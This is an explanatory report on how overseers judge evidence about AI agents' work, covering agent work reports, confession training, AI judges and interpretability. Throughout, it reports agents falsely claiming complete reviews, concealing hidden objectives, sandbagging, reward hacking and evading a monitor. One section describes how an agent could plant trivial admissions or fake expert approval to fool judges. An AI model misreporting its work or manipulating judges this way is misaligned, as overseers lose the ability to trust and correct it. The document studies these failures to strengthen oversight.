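An omission misleads when the reader assumes that anything unmentioned is fine and would decide differently if told otherwise. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured one such omission in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Across twelve models, the agents still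 left at least one file uncovered in 774 of 1,140 runs.

Of those 774 runs, 152 disclosed the gap, 213 left it out and 409 falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and the share that each group missed shows how much the gaps mattered:

| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.4% |
| Left files uncovered and did not say so | 42.0% |
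| Left files uncovered and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files uncovered and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap had done the least thorough reviews, but their readers knew to look further. Readers of the other reviews got a list of findings that appeared to come from a full review. In more than half of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered all the files, so even if every agent that did cover them said so, the claim would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.9.

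A report may also omit the condition under which a check passed, as with the mock client, or the fact that the agent never ran a test. An overseer can ask which version the agent tested, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. Asking does not guarantee an honest answer, since Smyth and colleagues asked about scope and 80 per cent of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. But an overseer can more easily use the trace to refute a specific false answer than to find a gap that the report never mentions.

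Penalising only false claims could lead agents to leave more out of their reports. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one, a chart button. Deleting that sentence from the report would remove the error, but also the accurate account of the other six places. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring reports separately from the work itself, and marking down reports that hedge too much as well as those that overstate.

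### Whether admissions deserve more weight

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with their own records. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial completion. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

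Courts have long given extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, reasoning that people seldom make them unless they are true. The same logic applies when an agent that wants approval reports its own failure, since it has little to gain from inventing one.

The AgentSWE figures fit this reasoning, though the sample is small. All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 claims of completion, which would happen only about 1.6 per cent of the time if they were scattered at random among the 61 reports. None of the 21 admissions was contradicted, but the true rate of contradicted admissions could still be as high as about 13 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

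Unflattering statements can also be false. In one of the nine contradicted reports, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The report also left out four tasks on which the agent had recorded a drop in performance.

An overseer should usually believe an admission but conclude very little from the absence of one. In the file reviews, 80 per cent of incomplete runs contained no admission, so the absence of one favours a complete review by a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2.

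### How an agent could exploit trust in admissions

Admitting a flaw makes the rest of a report more credible only while the admission is against the agent's interest. Suppose that 60 per cent of honest reports mention a minor flaw, but only 20 per cent of misleading ones do. Mentioning a flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of honesty. If agents learn that overseers trust such reports more, and start mentioning a trivial flaw in every misleading report, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the mention becomes slight evidence that the report is misleading. An overseer should therefore treat an admission as evidence of the fault it describes, and not as a reason to trust the rest of the report.

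An agent could also admit a small fault to draw attention away from a large one. For example, if it says it skipped a slow test, the overseer might not ask whether it ran any tests at all.

An agent may admit to a weakness because appearing weak serves its interests. For example, the model that deliberately failed Guan and colleagues' cybersecurity question would have had a reason to say that it could not answer. If appearing weak could benefit the agent, the overseer should check a claim of inability as carefully as a claim of success.

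### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to make admissions more frequent. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

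In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but some counts were wrong. In its confession, it acknowledged that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model complied. If it broke instructions in half of them, it would have left about 9 per cent of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, for example when the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession training would therefore have been little help to the user with the missing tables if the agent believed its repair had worked.

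The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. The weak judge's scores rose while the model's answers got worse according to a stronger evaluator. But the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge. This may not hold for a model that is good at inventing such stories, and the experiments were small.

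*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares training models to confess to setting up an anonymous tip line. The model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for the original misconduct. Confessing is therefore no longer against the model's interest, at least as far as training rewards go, so how much an overseer should trust a confession depends on how accurate confessions prove to be in tests. A model that cared about something beyond those rewards, such as being deployed, might still have a reason to hide its misconduct.

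Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method on GPT-4.1. They trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a hidden objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep the objective secret. Before training, it always denied having a hidden objective when asked directly. Afterwards, judging by the published scores, it admitted to one about 96 or 97 per cent of the time, and falsely confessed in at most 1 per cent of cases where it had none. On these tasks, a denial was uninformative before training, but afterwards would multiply the odds that the model had no hidden objective by 25 or more.

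They also gave the model an innocent second objective that it could cite when questioned, to test whether it would admit to that one and conceal the hidden one. The model revealed as much about the hidden objective as before in three of the four tasks. But the training did not make it less likely to pursue that objective. The researchers had also written the hidden objective into the model's instructions, and a model might find it harder to report an objective it had picked up in training.

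It is unclear how far such honesty carries over to ordinary work reports. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had reduced false claims by its o3 model by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete file reviews. Unlike o3's tasks, these reviews could be completed, so an agent could have avoided admitting failure by finishing them.

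Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a program was correct. A model could answer "correct" and receive a reward *b* without any check, or answer "buggy" and give an input meant to make the program fail, which earned *r* if a checker confirmed the failure. On a faulty program, a model that finds a valid failing input with probability *p* earns *pr* on average by answering "buggy" and *b* by bluffing "correct". Training should therefore favour honesty when *pr* is greater than *b*. One model started with a *p* of 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct".

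None of their runs above this threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly every faulty program. But when *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models called only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs correct. Even if they had caught every faulty program, a verdict of "buggy" would have been only about twice as likely for a faulty program as for a correct one. OpenAI's method should be less prone to such false alarms, because it rewards accurate confessions rather than the number of faults confessed. This holds only as far as the judge can tell a real fault from an invented one.

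## How human and AI readers judge the evidence they are shown

Training a model to confess works only as far as the judge can tell real faults from invented ones, and other evidence also depends on its reader. An empty list of tables rules out a working repair, but only for a reader who notices that line. Most of the likelihood ratios so far describe what a perfect reader could learn. An overseer who delegates the reading gets only a verdict, which may leave out information that was in the evidence and can add only what the reader already knows.

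### Sensitivity and threshold

Researchers have long used signal detection theory to study people who monitor machines. The theory separates two sources of error in a reader's judgments. Sensitivity is how well the reader can tell faulty work from sound work, and the decision threshold is how suspicious the work must look before the reader rejects it.

Suppose a reader forms an impression of how suspicious each repair looks. Measured in standard deviations, these impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 for working repairs and another centred on 2 for broken ones. The distance between the centres is the sensitivity, written *d′*, which is 2 here. The position of the threshold, written *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the centres. A negative *c* means that the reader leans toward rejecting.

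| Threshold | Broken repairs rejected | Working repairs rejected | Ratio of a rejection, for a broken repair | Ratio of an acceptance, for a working repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint (*c* = 0) | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| One unit lower (*c* = −1) | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 22 |

The reader has the same ability in both rows. If half the repairs are broken, its accuracy falls from 84 per cent in the first row to 74 per cent in the second. This could make the reader look less competent, although it has only become more suspicious. An overseer might correct the suspicion with different instructions, but a reader with low sensitivity has to be given better evidence or replaced.

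### Narrated checks and wrongful rejection

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this theory to test whether an assistant's account of its own checking makes AI judges gullible. Each of the 19 tasks was to find a restaurant that met several requirements, such as an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. An assistant recommended a restaurant that either met every requirement or failed exactly one. The judge saw the candidates, some real customer reviews and the recommendation, which it then accepted or rejected.

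The researchers varied the procedural trace, which is the assistant's account of its steps. Each recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, or a longer account that went through every requirement. In the fullest version, the assistant also claimed to have re-examined one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement the restaurant failed. The traces all came from templates, so they were not evidence of any checking.

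Five models judged every combination three times, with and without labels showing which restaurant each review described. This produced 4,551 usable judgments. The traces did not make the judges miss errors. The judges rejected 99.3 per cent of the wrong recommendations when they saw no trace, and all of them when they saw one of the two longest traces. In 98 per cent of these rejections, they correctly named the requirement that the restaurant failed.

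But three of the five judges also rejected many more correct recommendations as the traces grew:

| Correct recommendations rejected | No trace, no labels | Fullest trace, no labels | No trace, labels | Fullest trace, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, showed no clear trend. Without labels, their rates rose from 22 to 30 per cent and from 26 to 37 per cent.

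With no trace and no labels, Qwen3-Next-80B was at most 1.7 times as likely to reject a recommendation when there was a real error as when there was not. With the fullest trace, the ratio was at most 1.04, so a rejection was almost no evidence of an error. The judge's confidence gave no useful warning either, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

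Without labels, judges complained in about 60 per cent of wrongful rejections that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that complaint. In about half of the wrongful rejections that remained, the judge treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. A longer trace contains more claims that such a judge could find unconfirmed. The judges were also told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and asked to verify its claims, which may have contributed.

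Averaged over the five judges without labels, the detailed trace lowered the share of missed errors from 1.4 per cent to zero but raised wrongful rejections from 39 to 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the work is faulty, this extra suspicion is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

The finding about missed errors is limited, because the review that exposed the error was always on the screen and the judge had only a handful of reviews to read. A confident narrative did not make judges disregard evidence that was easy to see, but the experiment did not test whether one can hide an error when the evidence is missing or buried. In the database repair, nobody had listed the tables when the agent gave its assurance, so a judge might have had little more than the agent's edit and its account of the edit.

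### One sentence from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could investigate for themselves. Each judge received the full record of an agent's work and tools for running code, querying databases and opening files. The researchers recorded the judge's verdict, then repeated the task with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

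This sentence overturned up to 40 per cent of a judge's correct verdicts in tests across four judges and five sets of tasks. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the work. With the sentence added, the judge again found all the rows but failed the work.

In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, asserting a fault in a note affected the judge far more than requesting a check for it. Notes had more effect with "definitely" than with "might", and more when they came from a domain expert than from another AI judge. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

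To find out how the judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the records of each judge's two investigations. For the two Claude judges, the panel attributed 67 and 75 per cent of the harmful reversals to over-trust. In these cases, the judge investigated much as before and stated the right conclusion in its own words, but then deferred to the expert. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented support for the expert's view. These shares are approximate because one of the Claude judges was also on the panel.

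The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. This doesn't show that investigating longer made them defer, because difficult cases could lead to both. But it gives an overseer no reason to expect that telling such a judge to investigate more will stop it from abandoning a correct verdict.

Some deference is reasonable because an expert's opinion is normally evidence. The added sentence always contradicted the judge, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, it corrected 30 per cent of wrong verdicts and overturned 18 per cent of right ones. The mistake is giving an unsupported assertion more weight than 200 rows the judge has just counted.

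A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the harmful reversals from 18 to 5 per cent, but it also cut the helpful ones from 30 to 12 per cent. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of sentence the judge would see, so it might work less well against a kind they hadn't anticipated.

### Whether the two results conflict

Chen and colleagues' judges nearly always caught errors despite false claims of careful checking, but a single false sentence swayed Brown and colleagues' judges. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in who made the claim and how hard it was to check.

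The restaurant traces came from the assistant whose work was under review, and the judges knew it made mistakes. The added sentence came from an expert with no apparent stake in the result. A careful reader would also trust the expert more, but would not ignore decisive evidence.

In both experiments, judgments of sound work usually worsened most. Brown and colleagues found that false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did in four of the five sets of tasks. A threshold that moves toward rejection could explain both this and the restaurant results, although Brown and colleagues did not estimate thresholds.

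Still, false notes of success persuaded some judges to approve failed work, which the restaurant traces almost never did. Evidence of failure was probably harder to find in a long record of an agent's work than in a few reviews. Neither team varied both the speaker and the difficulty of the task, so it is unclear which mattered more.

An agent might exploit this weakness by writing that an expert had approved its work. When Brown and colleagues placed their sentence in the middle of the agent's own record, it still had about half as much effect. One precaution is to get the judge's verdict before showing it anyone else's, then show it the other opinion and examine any case where it changes its verdict. The overseer could then still benefit from a helpful correction.

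### Substitutes for the source

A judge can also fail because it never saw the relevant evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious answer approved it all three times. When the same judge saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

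Giving judges the source document improved their accuracy more than using a more expensive judge did. The researchers tested three judges on 1,100 claims and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. With the document, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795.

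The researchers then tried materials that look like good substitutes for the source. In one test, a judge looked for false sentences in summaries of news articles, sometimes with the help of a correct summary written by a person.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A correct summary by a person | 0.552 | 85% |
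| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the person's summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The person's summary was accurate, but showing it to the judge removed most of the benefit of the article. Two good summaries can select different facts, so the judge flagged true sentences about facts the person had left out. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on the summary because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

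Giving the judge a correct answer did help when only one answer was acceptable. On such questions, a judge with the reference answer scored 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge with the source material and 0.645 for a judge with neither. Part of that advantage is automatic, because a correct answer will match the reference. Most software repairs are more like summaries, since a correct patch can differ from the developers' own.

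The judge made even more false accusations when it was given a document from a different question. With a wrong document of similar length to the right one, it made 20.9 false accusations per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the right one. With the wrong document, it also found more of the real errors than it did with no document, but apparently only because it flagged more of the text.

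When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, it found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms. These sentences made up 11 per cent of the source. An overseer could shorten a long log in the same way, as long as the agent does not choose the extract.

### Acting on a judge that cannot see the requirements

Many systems send a judge's complaints back to the model, which then revises its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length or format. The responses initially met 84 per cent of the requirements.

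That share fell to 70 per cent after the models revised once using complaints from a judge that saw only the response. In those revisions, they fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements they had already met. The share reached 87 per cent when the models were told to revise without being given complaints, 88 per cent when they had complaints from a judge that saw the instructions, and 90 per cent when they had an exact list of failures from the checking program.

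Few real judges see only the response. In a more realistic version with 300 responses, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and the share still fell by 8 percentage points. Repeated rounds of complaints from the judge that saw only the response made the results steadily worse.

Telling a model to revise without giving a reason also did damage. On arithmetic problems, it led the model to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions, which was worse than the effect of the uninformed judge. Telling an agent to "look again" can thus harm correct work if the agent has nothing new to check it against. For the database repair, asking the agent to list the tables would be safer than expressing general doubt.

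Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 predictions in advance and tested 81, but only 32 met the thresholds they had set. The main contrasts described here held up, including the value of the source, the trouble with the extra summary and the harm from uninformed complaints. The exact effect sizes may not carry over to other tasks.

### People reading an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology company, and eight took part in both of the first two studies. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside summaries and screenshots.

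In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. On another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

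Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter presentations of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants assessed it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants used each presentation on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

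Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can follow one and still misread a price. But participants who saw only requirements and assumptions sometimes felt lost without knowing how the agent had reached its answer, and they consulted the full record more often than those with the flowchart or linked text.

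The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that combined the list of requirements with links into the full record. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
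| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the new display, people who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But people spotted no more errors than before, and overall accuracy rose slightly because they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. With either display, people were only about twice as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one.

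With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than those who accepted a correct one, so an overseer could have treated low confidence as a reason to check again. With the new display, the two groups were equally confident. The numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible cause. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record described as met, whether or not it was, which made the agent's claims look independently checked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these prominent ticks contributed to the false confidence.

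These participants leaned toward accepting, while the restaurant judges leaned toward rejecting. An overseer cannot assume which way a reader will err, and a single accuracy figure will not show it. The overseer could give the reader some work known to be sound and some known to be faulty, then count how often the reader rejects the sound work and accepts the faulty work. Those counts would show whether the reader's threshold for accepting work is the problem.

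### Internal activity and its few readers

Researchers can also try to make sense of the numbers a model computes as it works, an approach called interpretability. The model does not write these numbers for a reader, so a fluent lie in its report need not change what researchers can learn from them. But very few people can read the results, so it is unclear whom this evidence could persuade.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internal activity alone would persuade too few people. Suppose a well-tested method for reading that activity indicates that an action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental, but no person can see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that the people in charge would withdraw a valuable model on that basis. It expects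 that evidence strong enough to prompt a costly decision must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal readings. They could lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly harmful, though Redwood warns that someone who searches hard enough may be able to make any model look bad. They could also help explain why a model had sabotaged some research. People who trust a reading could take precautions that require little effort, and a company could commit in advance to act if a particular detector raised an alarm.

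People do act on some evidence that they cannot read, such as a DNA match. They can rely on the laboratory because others have tested its methods on samples of known origin. This suggests that the obstacle may partly be a lack of validation. If a deception detector had a long record of correct results on known cases, a manager might trust it without understanding it.

### The shortage of known cases

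Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the examples, reliably labeled as deceptive or honest, needed to validate a detector of strategic deception. The correct label for each example depends on what the model believed and intended.

In one example, a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have planned to deceive the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording without any such plan. A reader cannot tell which from the summaries alone.

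Many other examples come from fictional scenarios that encourage a model to deceive, which the model may interpret as a request to role-play. A prompt can also appear to change what a model believes, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers could be sincere.

Bad labels can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a test contains 100 examples labelled as deceptive, of which 80 are really role-play. A detector that flags all the role-play and none of the genuine deception would score 80 per cent.

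Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements a model believes are false and ignore its intentions. They could take labels from the model's chain-of-thought, train models to deceive, or collect cases from ordinary use. They could also hope that a detector that works on simple cases will work on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues think all these approaches are worth trying but doubt they are enough. For example, labels from chain-of-thought were sound for the models of 2025 but may not remain so.

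Detectors may do better with behaviour that is easier to label, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Researchers can often confirm from the model's actions that it cheated, without deciding whether it meant to deceive anyone. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when models cheat in this way. Goodfire built probes that detect the signal as the model works. This also fits Redwood's advice, because the probe can point a reader to behaviour that the reader can then inspect.

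### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic has been working on a more readable form of this evidence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that starts with two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives the numbers from one point in the model's computation and writes a description of them.
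2. The second copy sees only this description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction.

Leaving something important out of a description should make the reconstruction worse, which discourages the first copy from leaving it out. Anthropic's researchers used such descriptions when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They supported these findings with other methods.

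The description is easier to read than the numbers but harder to trust. It is text from a model, whereas the numbers were not written for a reader, and few overseers could check the description against them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description might include a plausible detail that the second copy ignores, or use a word in a sense that only the two copies share. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three models tested, but that does not guarantee that any particular sentence is true.

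Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but it now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason Lindsey gives is that models' written reasoning may reveal less as they improve, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn toward practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

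Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. But AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood".

For now, an overseer can use a translated reading as a reason to look for evidence that others can check. Suppose a translation had suggested, during the database repair, that the agent doubted its edit would create the tables. The user would then have had good reason to list the tables before accepting the work, and anyone could have seen that the list was empty. The translation alone would not have proved that the agent was lying, or even that the repair had failed.

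## Matching evidence to the question and checking one kind against another

A translated reading of the agent's doubts could prompt the user to list the tables, but only the list would show whether they existed. The table below compares the five formats on four questions an overseer might ask about an action. Each cell roughly rates how strongly the format constrains the answer and gives the easiest way to misrepresent it. The ratings assume the agent can't write to records kept by others.

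| Format | Was the action taken? | Did it have the claimed result? | Why was it taken? | Was anything left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurement | Weak. Take credit for someone else's change | Strong. Stage what is measured, as with empty tables | None. Offer a good result as proof of good intent | Weak. Fix only what the overseer will measure |
| Tool output or receipt | Strong for that call. Quote an older call | Moderate. Choose a call that succeeds either way | Very weak. Present a routine call as a deliberate check | Weak. Show one pass out of many runs |
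| Execution trace | Strong where the recorder reaches. Act inside a script that the log only names | Weak, unless the agent looked at the result. Let an edit stand for its effect | Weak. Add steps that look diligent | Strong if nearly complete. Use a channel that nobody records |
| Chain-of-thought | Weak. Describe a step and never take it | Weak. Assume success and reason from there | Strong if it reveals a bad reason, weak if it gives an innocent one. Leave the real reason unwritten | Weak. Don't mention it |
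| Work report | Weak, except for admissions. Invent the step | Weak. Describe a real edit as a working repair | Weak. Supply a plausible reason afterwards | Very weak. Leave it out |

### Why no single ranking works

A measurement is better than a trace for checking whether the repair worked. But the trace is better for checking whether the agent deleted anything along the way, because the required tables could be in order even if it had. The user would need the chain-of-thought to learn much about the agent's reasons.

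No row of the table is best for every decision, so by Blackwell's standard no format is more informative than all the others. Even the work report, which is the easiest to falsify, doesn't come last in every column, because a doubtful explanation is more informative about motives than a list of tables. The ratings may change as models improve, especially for the chain-of-thought.

### Checking a report claim by claim

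Because the formats have different weaknesses, an overseer can check one against another. Suppose the agent had reported that it added the set-up calls, that the routine ran without errors, and that the tables now exist before the indexers need them. The user could check this report in five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that could be true or false separately. Here there are three.
2. For each claim, name a record that would look different if the claim were false. These would be the edited file, the saved output of the routine, and a list of the tables.
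3. Find each record and confirm that the model did not write it. The agent's own notes don't count.
4. Check that the record concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim.
5. Mark every other claim as unsupported, and decide which of them deserve a new check.

If nobody had listed the tables, the third claim would remain unsupported, though it could still be true. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that installing some packages had created a file, as such installations normally do. Their detector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, but the human annotators accepted it.

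The fourth step catches evidence that is genuine but about the wrong version. Another agent in their collection said that a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or set of changes submitted for review). The agent had pushed the fix to the right branch, but the project had merged the PR more than an hour before the fix existed. In AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues found that four of the six unsupported reports about newly built agents were based on code that had never run in its final form.

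Agents may not replace outdated evidence on their own. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), all 17 systems tested scored zero on tasks where the available evidence was out of date and the agent had to get current evidence before continuing.

An overseer who can't check every claim could start with claims about how code behaves. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found errors in 5.5 per cent of agents' claims about what a task required, 13.5 per cent of those about existing code and 14.7 per cent of those about code they had yet to write. The assurance about the tables depended on how an existing routine behaved, so it belonged to one of the groups with a higher error rate.

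### A real record that does not support the claim

Confirming that a cited record exists is much easier than confirming that it supports the claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests the two separately. Each receipt ties the exact wording of a claim to the cited passage, the version of the source and the agent's actions up to that point. This prevents anyone from moving a valid receipt to a different claim.

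The researchers tried 1,280 such swaps between claims, runs and versions, and the system detected 1,275. When they kept a citation and a log without linking them, they detected only 18 per cent of the swaps between claims. These results assume that nobody has compromised the recorder.

The separate test of support was less reliable. The simplest version accepted a claim if at least half of its words appeared in the cited passage. By that rule, "the routine created no tables" would support "the routine created tables". The researchers designed 16 claims with valid receipts to exploit this weakness, and this version accepted all of them.

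The published scores for 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages imply that the word-matching rule accepted 89 per cent of supported claims and 32 per cent of unsupported ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. A version that also looked for contradictions accepted 85 per cent and 7 per cent, a ratio of about 12. Acceptance is therefore useful evidence that a claim is supported, but much weaker evidence than the near-perfect detection of swaps might suggest.

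Checking that the things named in a claim exist would also miss most errors. Only 11.3 per cent of the confirmed errors in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* referred to the wrong object, while most described a real object incorrectly.

Even a relevant test can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a task that required a program to forward requests to flush its output, that is, to send any text held in memory to its destination at once. One agent made the program flush after every write, but an explicit request to flush still did nothing. The test wrote some text, requested a flush, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had occurred, so it passed because of the flushes that the writes had caused.

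A second agent fixed the fault properly and passed the same test, so the result could not distinguish the two patches. Gao could tell them apart by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before making the request.

Gao also found that an overseer who grades AI models only on their verdicts can miss bad readings of the evidence. In another experiment, models gave 122 verdicts on test results, all correct, but 16 of the responses misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed.

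### Starting from the goal

Splitting a report into claims can't reveal what the report omits. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's goal instead. A model splits the goal into requirements. For each step of the trace, it notes whether the agent acted as if each requirement was met, and points to the entries that show this. Software discards pointers to entries that don't exist or are of the wrong type. If the agent treated a requirement as met without evidence, the software labels it "ungrounded". A model then turns these records into a short narrative.

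For the database repair, one requirement would be that the tables exist before the indexers start. Ideally, the system would label this requirement ungrounded. But although the system separates tool results from the agent's own text, it accepts either as evidence, and it labels a requirement "self grounded" if only the agent's text supports it. If the agent had written in its notes that the tables now existed, the system might have given the requirement that label instead. An overseer should therefore treat self-grounded requirements as unsupported.

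The researchers compared the system's records with human annotations of 32 traces from agents that answered questions. An entry counted as a failure if any detail was wrong. On average, the records matched 82 per cent of the annotated entries, compared with 6 per cent when the same model filled in the whole form in one attempt. The system can't explain anything that the trace does not record.

### Combining facts with a solver

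A reader can have all the facts and still combine them wrongly. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses software to combine them. In one example, an agent is booking a trip to Paris with a budget of $800, and the hotel booking must start on the day the traveller arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March, a day too early.

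The system extracts the costs and dates from the trace, using ordinary software where it can and a language model for the rest. It also translates the user's request into formal rules, which an automatic solver applies to these costs and dates. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel booking starts a day too early, so the solver rejects the trip.

Across three sets of tasks and seven agents, this method was between 5 and 31 percentage points more accurate than asking the same model for a verdict directly. A small judge was also more than 90 per cent accurate at judging whether agents with ten times as many parameters were being deceptive.

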